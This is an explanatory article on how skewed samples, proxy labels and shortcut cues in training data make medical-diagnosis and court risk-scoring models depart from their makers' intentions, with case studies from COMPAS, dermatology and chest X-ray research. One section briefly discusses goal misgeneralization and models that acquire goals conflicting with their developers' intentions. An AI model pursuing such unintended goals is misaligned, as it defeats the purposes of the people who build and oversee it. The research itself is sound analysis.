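# How biased or misapplied training data causes misalignment in machine learning used for high-stakes decisions

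## How a system that learns from data can depart from its makers' intentions

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that people wrote. Hospitals use such programs to read scans and to identify patients who need attention soon. Courts in the United States use them, or simpler scoring formulas built from the same kind of data, to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. A hospital's examples may leave out some patients, record something other than what the hospital cares about, or come from a place unlike the one where the program is used. The program can then do what its training rewarded and still behave in ways its makers never wanted. Many researchers call this misalignment, though they disagree about how broadly the term should apply.

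### Learning from labelled examples

Most of these systems come from supervised learning. The makers collect training data, a stock of past cases. Each case has an input (the facts about it) and a recorded label (the answer attached to it). For a program that reads chest X-rays, the input is the image and the label might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The makers also choose a loss, a formula that scores how far a guess lies from the label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training then searches a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest average loss:

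average loss = (1/n) × [J(f(x₁), y₁) + J(f(x₂), y₂) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here *n* is the number of examples, *f* is a candidate model, each *x* is an input, each *y* is its recorded label, and *J* is the loss. For a neural network, the search proceeds through small corrections. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), the writer Brian Christian explains that the network predicts what is in a picture, and the training program compares the prediction with the label, then slightly adjusts the network's internal multipliers to bring the next prediction closer to the label. After enough rounds, the network often correctly identifies what is in pictures that were not in its training data.

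The makers want the system to predict an intended target, such as a patient's need for care, for the people it will serve. If *y\** stands for that target, they want a small average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y\**) over all of those people. Nobody can compute that average during training, so they have to use the formula above instead.

### Three gaps

The people in the training data may differ from the people the system serves. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of data from a smartphone app, which under-represent older and poorer people because they are less likely to own smartphones. A model can do badly on those people and still have a low average loss, because they make up a small share of the data.

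The recorded label may differ from the intended target. Developers cannot look up whether a released defendant committed a crime, so they use arrest as the label. Similarly, they use the painkillers a doctor prescribed as the label for a patient's pain. Both examples, which come from Suresh and Guttag, are proxy labels, meaning recorded labels that stand in for a target nobody measured. Collecting more cases does not help, because the new cases use the same proxy.

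Training data may come from a different setting than the one where the system is used. Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk scores, built one of its pretrial scales on data from 2,831 felony defendants in a Kent County, Michigan, study, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). Those data could describe Kent County perfectly and still mislead a court in another state, where the police make arrests differently. Suresh and Guttag put a change of city in the same category as a missing group, but the two are worth separating because a missing group requires data on more people from the same place, while a move requires data from the new place. A change of purpose can do the same damage. *ECHO* (2025) describes one common form, in which a tool designed to assist a person ends up acting alone.

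Developers normally check a model on a test set of cases they held back from training. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples. It does little to reveal the three gaps, because the test cases usually come from the same clinics or courthouses as the training cases and carry the same kind of label.

### Misalignment and its neighbours

A system is misaligned when it does what its training rewarded but not what its designers intended. Suppose a hospital wants a model that ranks emergency patients by how urgently each needs a doctor. The hospital has no record of urgency, so it trains the model to predict how long each past patient waited, and treats a shorter wait as a sign of greater urgency. But staff always saw ambulance arrivals first, however mild their complaints. The model learns to predict waiting times accurately, as it was trained to, and therefore ranks an ambulance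 arrival with a sprained ankle above a man who walked in with a heart attack.

If the same hospital has a good label but a thermometer that reads a little high or low at random, a borderline patient may land above the cut-off on one reading and below it on the next. This random error has no consistent direction, so averaging repeated readings reduces it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the two kinds of error by splitting a model's error into squared bias (how far its average answer is from the right one) and variance (how much its answers scatter around that average). The paper associates misalignment with bias. In repeated runs of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. A fixed scoring formula always gives the same answer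 to the same inputs, so its mistakes come from noisy inputs, a sample too small to determine the rule, or one of the three gaps.

Lack of capability is a different problem. If the hospital's model receives only a patient's age and temperature, it will miss internal bleeding, and relabelling the data will not help, because those inputs carry too little information about bleeding.

A model can be unfair and still do what its makers intended. The hospital's managers might decide to rank patients by ability to pay, and the model might do so, though most people would object. The ambulance model, by contrast, might make mistakes equally often for men and women, or for rich and poor, and still be misaligned.

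Misuse is turning a working system to an end its designers oppose, as when an insurer obtains sound triage scores and uses them to drop expensive customers. A judge who relies in good faith on a score built for another purpose is harder to classify. Because the judge acts without malice, the case belongs with problems caused by the gap between the setting a system was built for and the one where it is used.

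All these judgments depend on knowing what the designers intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that anyone who reconstructs the intention after the event can call almost any harm "unintended". A system can also be misaligned without causing harm, or cause harm by accident while aligned. Anyone who claims that a system is misaligned therefore needs a statement of its purpose from before the harm occurred.

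The word "bias" can be confusing because it has both a statistical and a social sense. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it is, because people are missing or measurements err in one direction. They use "societal bias" for objectionable social arrangements that accurate data record. In their example, perfectly measured crime data would have no statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social structures, including decisions about what counts as a crime. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, so results showing 5 per cent women would match the facts. Whether the search would be misaligned depends on whether its designers wanted that match. Google changed its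 results to show more women, which suggests that it did not want one.

### The argument, and a test for it

The claim that flawed data cause misalignment runs like this:

1. Training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.
2. When the data leave people out, carry a proxy label or come from another setting, a model the designers would reject can have a lower average loss than the model they want.
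3. The usual checks rely on data with the same flaw, so the designers do not notice.
4. They put the model to work on cases where the rejected model and the wanted one give different answers.

The conclusion is that the system departs from its designers' intentions because of the data.

A flaw in the training data can cause training to select the wrong model only if it distorts the relation between the inputs and the target. Random labeling errors that are equally common for everyone largely cancel out in a big sample. Leaving a group out of the data can do little harm if the same signs predict the same disease in that group as in everyone else.

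The opening premise is also too simple, because developers choose the family of models, the loss and the cut-off as well as the data. Suresh and Guttag later added "learning bias" to their scheme, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes as modelling choices that amplify differences in performance. Finding a flaw in the data of a badly behaved model is therefore not enough to show that the data caused the behaviour.

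A counterfactual test can show that the training data affected a system's behaviour. The tester changes the data, holds everything else fixed (the learning method, the loss, the cut-off and the people who act on the output), and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Suresh and Guttag tell a story that shows how changing the training data can test whether it causes a model's errors, and how the result can be misread. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector gets better at recognizing women's smiles. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women low. He also adds data on women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are human ratings of candidates and the problem is in those ratings. His result is evidence against the shortage of women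 in the sample as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the labels. He needed to replace the ratings with some record of who was actually qualified.

The change to the training data has to match the suspected gap, which may mean adding the missing people, replacing the label, or retraining on cases from the place where the system is used. Often nobody recorded the better data, so the test can only be a thought experiment or a simulation.

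### Is "alignment" the right word?

*The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) groups gender-biased résumé filters and algorithms for bail and parole with possible threats to human existence. Grabb (2024), in a review of the book, quotes Christian's definition of the problem as how to ensure that models capture human norms and values, understand what people mean and "above all, do what we want". An NVIDIA summary of a podcast with Christian lists biased data, and datasets used incorrectly or out of context, among the causes of misalignment.

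He argued to Wiblin and Harris that people want machine-learning systems to do what they want, whether the system is a six-parameter formula that recommends parole or a language model with 100 billion parameters. He called work on the two "kind of the same project". He said about half the people he spoke to while writing the book disagreed, though he thought opinion had since moved his way.

Some researchers use "misalignment" more narrowly, for systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), limits misaligned behaviour to unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. By this definition, a trading program that tries to make money, as its designers intended, but misjudges a stock is incompetent rather than misaligned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, likewise study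 programs that learn to pursue an undesired goal competently, which can happen even when the designers specified the right goal.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that measures which normally help a system cope with new situations can backfire if it has the wrong goal, because they make it better at planning towards that goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, class harms from models that merely repeat the biases in their data as harms of incompetence. They argue that remedies can conflict, because making a language model less prone to invent facts also makes it more capable, which a researcher who fears an AI takeover may not welcome.

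This division is awkward because data failures fall on both sides of it. A diagnostic model that does badly on patients missing from its sample resembles Carlsmith's trading program, because it is built for the right task and does it badly. A risk score trained on arrest data may predict arrests very well, and a better algorithm with more data may predict them better still without getting any better at predicting who commits crimes. Such a score is competent at the wrong task, even if few people would say that a points formula "pursues" anything.

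Recent safety literature also traces misaligned goals to data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. It names two causes, an imperfect proxy for the intended goal and incorrect general lessons drawn from the training data. Christian's broad use of the term therefore seems more helpful for tracing causes, though it does not imply that a parole formula and a superintelligence need the same remedy.

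### Medicine and the courts

Diagnostic and triage models take images, test results or medical records and return a probability of disease or a place in a queue. A clinician usually decides how to use the result. In an interview with Hamilton, *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (2024), Christian described doctors trying to make sense of models that are "incredible but unreliable". Some tools work on whole populations. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) discusses a health-risk tool, applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States, that used patients' predicted costs as a measure of how sick they would be.

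In criminal justice, these systems usually produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates a person's chance of a future event such as rearrest. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its maker, equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells software for every stage from pretrial release to parole, according to its *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019). COMPAS uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists items including the number of past arrests, how often the person moved house in the last year, and how many friends have ever been arrested. Each scale gives a score from 1 to 10. On the main risk scales, 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

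These scores are ranks within a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of rearrest. But when DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, examined 16,303 probation cases, about a tenth fell at each score, and the rearrest rate rose with each increase in score.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how a court may use such a score in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and his high COMPAS scores. Yet the report containing the scores stated that they were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge's use of the scores fits poorly with that purpose, which was stated before the sentencing.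 A defence expert also said that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other independent factors supported it, and allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. The court also required warnings about those limits to accompany the scores, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS that year had started a long dispute over whether the tool is fair to Black defendants.

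The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simpler and more open. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, and four states have adopted it statewide. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) specifies nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, criminal history and missed hearings, and leave out race, ethnicity and geography. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, points for these factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, along with a flag for a new violent arrest. Each local system draws up its own table linking scores to conditions of release.

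The judge decides whether to detain a defendant. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) watched virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and found that judges often departed from the pretrial assessment tool's recommendations. Even a large national dataset does not eliminate the differences between settings. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) reports that researchers want each jurisdiction to validate a tool locally before using it.

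### Counting errors in 100 cases

Arguments about both kinds of system rely on a few error measures. In a hypothetical case, a court releases 100 defendants after a tool has flagged some of them as high risk, and a clerk later checks who was rearrested.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

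The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged, here 16 of 70 (about 23 per cent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it failed to flag, here 6 of 30 (20 per cent). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who went on to have the outcome, here 24 of 40 (60 per cent).

Calibration applies to tools that state a probability. This tool would be calibrated if it gave every flagged person a 60 per cent risk and everyone else a 10 per cent risk, because 24 of the 40 flagged people and 6 of the other 60 were rearrested. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. This tool's AUC is about 0.79. The same calculations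 apply to a diagnostic model, with "has the disease" in place of "rearrested".

All these figures depend on the recorded label being correct. If all 30 rearrested people had committed new offences, and 12 of the 54 people in the "not flagged, not rearrested" cell had too without the police catching them, the table would be the same. But the tool would have missed 18 of the 42 people who offended, a false negative rate of 43 per cent instead of 20, and the group with a stated risk of 10 per cent would have offended at a rate of 30 per cent.

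## Training samples that leave people out

The table of 100 defendants pools everyone, so it would not show whether the tool served one group badly. A common reason a tool does so is that its training sample is unrepresentative, meaning that the mix of people in it differs from the mix the tool will serve. A skin-cancer classifier has this flaw if it learned almost entirely from white patients and a clinic uses it on many Black patients. But even a sample that matches the population exactly can contain too few people from a small group for a model to learn much about them.

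### How a low average neglects a small group

Suppose 90 per cent of the patients in a training set belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. Model 1 is wrong about 5 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B. Model 2 is wrong about 10 per cent of each. Their average errors are:

Model 1: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

Model 2: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 10%

Training produces Model 1, although a hospital that wants reliable diagnoses for everyone would probably choose Model 2. If the two groups were the same size, Model 1's average error would be 17.5 per cent and training would produce Model 2 instead. The result changes when group B makes up 20 per cent of the sample.

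A developer can get the same switch by reweighting, for example by counting each patient in group B nine times. This changes which model has the lower average but adds no new patients. If the group has few patients, the model may memorise them and do no better on new patients from that group.

The same arithmetic limits what a good average on a test set can prove. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate the lowest sensitivity (the share of sick patients a tool flags) that a group could have behind a given overall figure:

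lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of the patients

An average sensitivity can hide a much lower sensitivity for one group of patients. Published sensitivities for Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product, averaged 84 per cent, and women made up about 47 per cent of the patients. At worst, if the tool detected every case in men, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66 per cent. If a group made up 14 per cent of the patients, the tool could miss every case in that group and still have an overall sensitivity of 84 per cent. These calculations use each group's share of all patients, but strictly they should use its share of the patients who have the disease.

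### Three reasons for a gap

A model may do worse on a group of patients because its training data included too few of them. Either the model never learned how a disease looks in those patients, or its errors on them counted for too little in the average error that training minimizes. More data on the group fixes both problems.

The relation between the input and the disease may also differ between groups. Suppose a blood marker above 15 signals heart damage in women, while healthy men often reach 30. A single cut-off will miss sick women or flag healthy men, however much data the developer collects on each sex. It may help to train a separate model for each sex, although each would learn from only part of the data, or to give one model the patient's sex as an input.

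Finally, the task may be harder for one group because the input contains less information about the disease. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) mentions breast density, which varies between groups of women and can make cancer harder to diagnose. The hospital needs a different input, such as ultrasound, because neither training on more mammograms nor using a separate model will fix the problem. This kind of gap is closer to a lack of capability than to misalignment.

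Developers can tell these causes apart by experiment. If the model's error on a group keeps falling as developers add patients from that group, the training data had too few of them. If a model trained only on the group outperforms a pooled model trained on the same number of the group's patients, the relation between the inputs and the outcome probably differs for that group. If the error levels off above that of other patients even in a model trained only on the group, the task may be harder for that group, although bad labels can produce the same pattern.

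### Adding the missing people

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled experiment on leaving patients out of training data. The team used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. They built training sets of 48,568 images each, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images coming from women. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits and tested each model on men and women separately.

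Models trained only on men had a lower AUC on women, and vice versa. When one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. The pattern held for three network designs and in a second X-ray collection.

The training set stayed the same size, so the drop must have come from who was in it. A model trained on the balanced set also performed about as well for each sex as one trained only on that sex, despite having half as many images of that sex. This suggests that including men's X-rays did not seriously distort what the model learned about women, so the drop is better explained by too few examples than by a difference between the sexes in how images relate to disease.

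Larrazabal and colleagues removed patients on purpose, but developers of skin-cancer classifiers had already left some out. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images, 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so each image had a laboratory diagnosis. The team sorted patients by the Fitzpatrick scale of skin types and matched 207 images of dark skin with 208 of light skin, mainly by diagnosis, age, sex and date. They then tested three existing classifiers, and also tried fine-tuning the two whose internals they had, which means continuing a model's training on new cases.

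| Classifier | AUC in its original tests | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin after fine-tuning | Dark skin after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm, a skin cancer classifier, did no better than chance on dark skin. It detected 69 per cent of the cancers on light skin and 23 per cent of those on dark skin. The gap disappeared in both classifiers that were fine-tuned on images of diverse skin tones.

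This makes it unlikely that photographs of dark skin contain too little information. The fine-tuned classifiers beat three dermatologists who judged the same photographs of dark skin. The dermatologists had a sensitivity of 59 per cent on dark skin and 72 per cent on light skin. The paper notes that dermatology teaching materials also lack darker skin tones, so this gap may reflect the same shortage of examples rather than a harder task.

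It is less clear how much of the improvement came from adding images of dark skin. DeepDerm also improved on light skin, from 0.61 to 0.72, which a shortage of dark-skinned patients cannot explain. The new images differed from the old training data in other ways. They included uncommon diseases and lesions ambiguous enough to need a biopsy, and the HAM 10000 classifier had previously been trained only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Fine-tuning on the light-skin images alone would help separate these effects.

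Changing the training method without changing the data helped much less. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version with 440 images, tested three methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups. One of them, GroupDRO, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. It reached an AUC of 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as ordinary training. No weighting scheme can do much for patients who barely appear in the data, but this was also a weak test of the method, because the training images had no skin-tone labels and the team had to use the source of each image as a stand-in.

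The problem has persisted since these classifiers. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the pooled AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. Progress is also hard to measure because the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset is small, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

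### When balanced data leave a gap

A model can perform unequally across groups even when its training data includes equal numbers from each. A Harvard Medical School team examined four AI models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides, using slides from 20 cancer types. The school's account of the December 2025 study, Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, reports that accuracy differed by patients' self-reported race, gender or age in about 29 per cent of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models struggled to distinguish lung cancer subtypes in African American and male patients.

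The first of the team's three explanations was that some groups had supplied fewer slides. But the models sometimes did worse on a group even when the numbers were comparable. The second explanation was that some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models became better at diagnosing them there. This is still largely a shortage of examples, but counting each group's slides doesn't reveal it, because a group can supply half of all slides and very few with a particular cancer. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, warns that there are sometimes not enough cases in the world to correct such an imbalance.

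The remaining explanation was that the models used certain mutations as a sign of cancer type, and did worse in groups where those mutations are rarer. In this case the relation between input and disease differs between groups, so more slides from the same patients would not necessarily help.

The team's correction, FAIR-Path, trains the model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. Harvard reports that it reduced diagnostic disparities by around 88 per cent without fully representative data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", which would make that figure a best case. Harvard's account omits each group's accuracy after the correction, so it does not show whether the disparities shrank because accuracy fell for the better-served groups.

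Playing down group differences is not always wise. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*, a 2026 study of electrocardiograms, argues that age and sex change how a doctor should read a heart trace. Of the fairness methods the study compared, one that removed demographic information from the model had the lowest accuracy, while reweighting the training data left much of the gap between groups in place. The study's own model uses age and sex to adjust how it reads each trace. Whether a developer should suppress or supply information about a patient's group seems to depend on whether that information helps to interpret the test.

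A broader objection is that balancing often changes nothing. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned a task and fine-tuned them on sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten points. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether fine-tuning included only them or none of them, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if fine-tuning had left that source out. The usual explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit. Some groups gained nothing even though they had been scarce in the earlier data, as did some on which the model had initially performed poorly.

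Alloula and colleagues propose that how much the balance of groups in the training data matters depends on how the model represents those groups internally. If it represents men's and women's X-rays in much the same way, what it learns from one group also applies to the other, and the balance hardly matters. They prove a version of this for when only the model's last layer is retrained, and describe their evidence for a causal link as preliminary.

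Their result is easier to reconcile with the chest X-ray experiment than it appears. Before fine-tuning, the models had trained on a random sample of the full dataset, including the groups that fine-tuning left out. Larrazabal and colleagues started with networks trained only on ordinary photographs. Models may need some of their training data to come from a group, but not necessarily half.

Some gaps between groups remain even in large, balanced datasets. Of the three causes, a harder task for one group best explains these gaps. Balancing fixes a shortage of examples if the developer balances the number for each disease as well as the total. A different relation between input and disease is also less of a problem for a flexible network, because it can often infer a patient's sex or race from the image and learn a separate rule for each group. A simple scoring formula cannot do this, so a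 different relation could still explain its gaps.

There is some direct evidence that a diagnostic task can be harder for one group than another. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* describes a chest X-ray model that was trained only on women and still did worse on women than on men for pleural thickening and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). But it also cites later experiments suggesting that sex gaps in two widely used X-ray collections are due more to peculiarities of the datasets than to anatomy. It is convenient for developers to conclude that the task is harder, but they should do so only after checking the labels and looking for misleading cues in the images.

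### What developers report about patients

All of these checks require knowing who the patients were, and in 2026 the published record is still poor. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that validated 252 commercial radiology products, in searches that ended in November 2024. Of the studies, 392 (72 per cent) broke down their patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 (14 per cent) also reported how well the product worked for those groups, and eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. These figures cover the patients used to test a product, so even complete reporting of this kind would not describe the training data.

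*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, published in January 2026, examined products approved in Japan and found that none gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes an April 2026 study of more than 200 public collections of medical images, in which a third of the images had no age attached. Children accounted for 6,026 of the 512,608 images with a recorded age, or about 1.2 per cent.

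Better reporting would also require larger tests. Walston and colleagues worked out how many patients a study needs to measure a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity reliably for each sex. If a tenth of the patients have tuberculosis and the target sensitivity is 90 per cent, the study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. By the same method, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small.

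## Cues that predict the label only in the training data

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the intended target. A model can learn to rely on one even when the training set includes plenty of patients from every group, each with a correct diagnosis. In medical images, the shortcut is often a trace of where or how a technician took the picture.

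### How a model learns the hospital

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital for severe lung infections, where 900 of the patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a screening clinic, where 100 do. Technicians at each site put a small metal marker in the corner of the image to show left and right, and the two sites use different markers. A model that uses only the marker, predicting pneumonia for every hospital patient and no clinic patient, is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 patients, or 90 per cent. If a model that uses only the lungs is right 85 per cent of the time, the marker is the better cue, and a network trained on these X-rays comes to rely on it. The network will probably learn both cues, and classify a doubtful X-ray as pneumonia if it came from the hospital.

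The held-back X-rays come from the same two sites, so the marker still predicts who is ill and the model's accuracy looks excellent. The model becomes unreliable when a third hospital uses it, because that hospital's markers carry no information about who is ill.

The developer has to break the link between site and disease, for example by collecting X-rays of sick and healthy patients in the same proportion from each site. Adding patients can fix a missing group, but here more X-rays from the same two sites would only repeat the pattern. Better labels would not help either, because the labels are already right.

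### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found almost exactly this situation in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an Indiana hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

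A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The pooled figure can be higher than both because the AUC measures how often a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one, and in roughly three-quarters of the pooled pairs the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model that uses only the hospital, and not the image, ranks all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues tested such a model, and its AUC was 0.861.

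A separate network, trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It relied heavily on the metal markers, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, nearly three-quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

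To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the model to rely on the hospital, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. Only the split of the cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
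|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

This was a counterfactual test, since only the data changed. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and the advantage disappeared in Indiana. The evidence for these inflated scores is solid, but it is less certain that the models trained on unbalanced data did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

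The labels were also imperfect, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. This helps to explain the high rate there. But the same program labelled the Mount Sinai patients in all five sets, so this flaw does not easily explain why the results changed between sets.

Training only on a hospital's own patients doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only after looking through the images by hand.

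Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube. It could then pass tests at a dozen hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, researchers built COVID-19 detectors by taking positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, sometimes a collection of children's X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, using 408 positive images from a public collection of journal figures and web pictures and negative images from the NIH collection. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis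 perfectly.

The models did well on held-back images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. The team then trained new models on the Valencian data, in which the positive and negative images came from the same region. Those models also did well on Valencian images but badly on images from other places.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, which some researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, had the same gap. The gap also remained when the positive test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that the Valencian cases were just harder to see.

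They also changed the X-rays directly. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative patient. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. Because this experiment changed the input to a finished model rather than the training data, as Zech's did, it shows more directly which cue the model uses, though only for the few images the team altered.

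The paper concludes that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease. The models lost half of that performance at new hospitals, and part of the rest probably came from cues such as the patient's position or sex, which a network can detect at any hospital. The paper inferred this rather than measuring it, but the inference is a good reason not to treat a test at one outside hospital as proof that a model relies on signs of the disease.

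Later work supports the idea that the problem was how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used detectors that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image. The detectors could separate positive from negative cases by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, although they looked only for particular cues. One of the three, BIMCV, had also supplied the positive cases for DeGrave's Valencian data, where the negatives came from a different collection. Apparently, even well-curated images can create shortcuts when someone combines them carelessly.

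### Rulers and ink on skin

Skin-cancer images contain similar cues. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a classifier that learned to associate the marks clinicians draw on skin with malignant lesions and produced 40 per cent more false positives on images with such marks. The article also describes a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which used cameras of different quality. Cancer doctors also often lay a ruler beside a tumour to track its growth, so a model can learn to treat a ruler or a certain camera as a sign of cancer.

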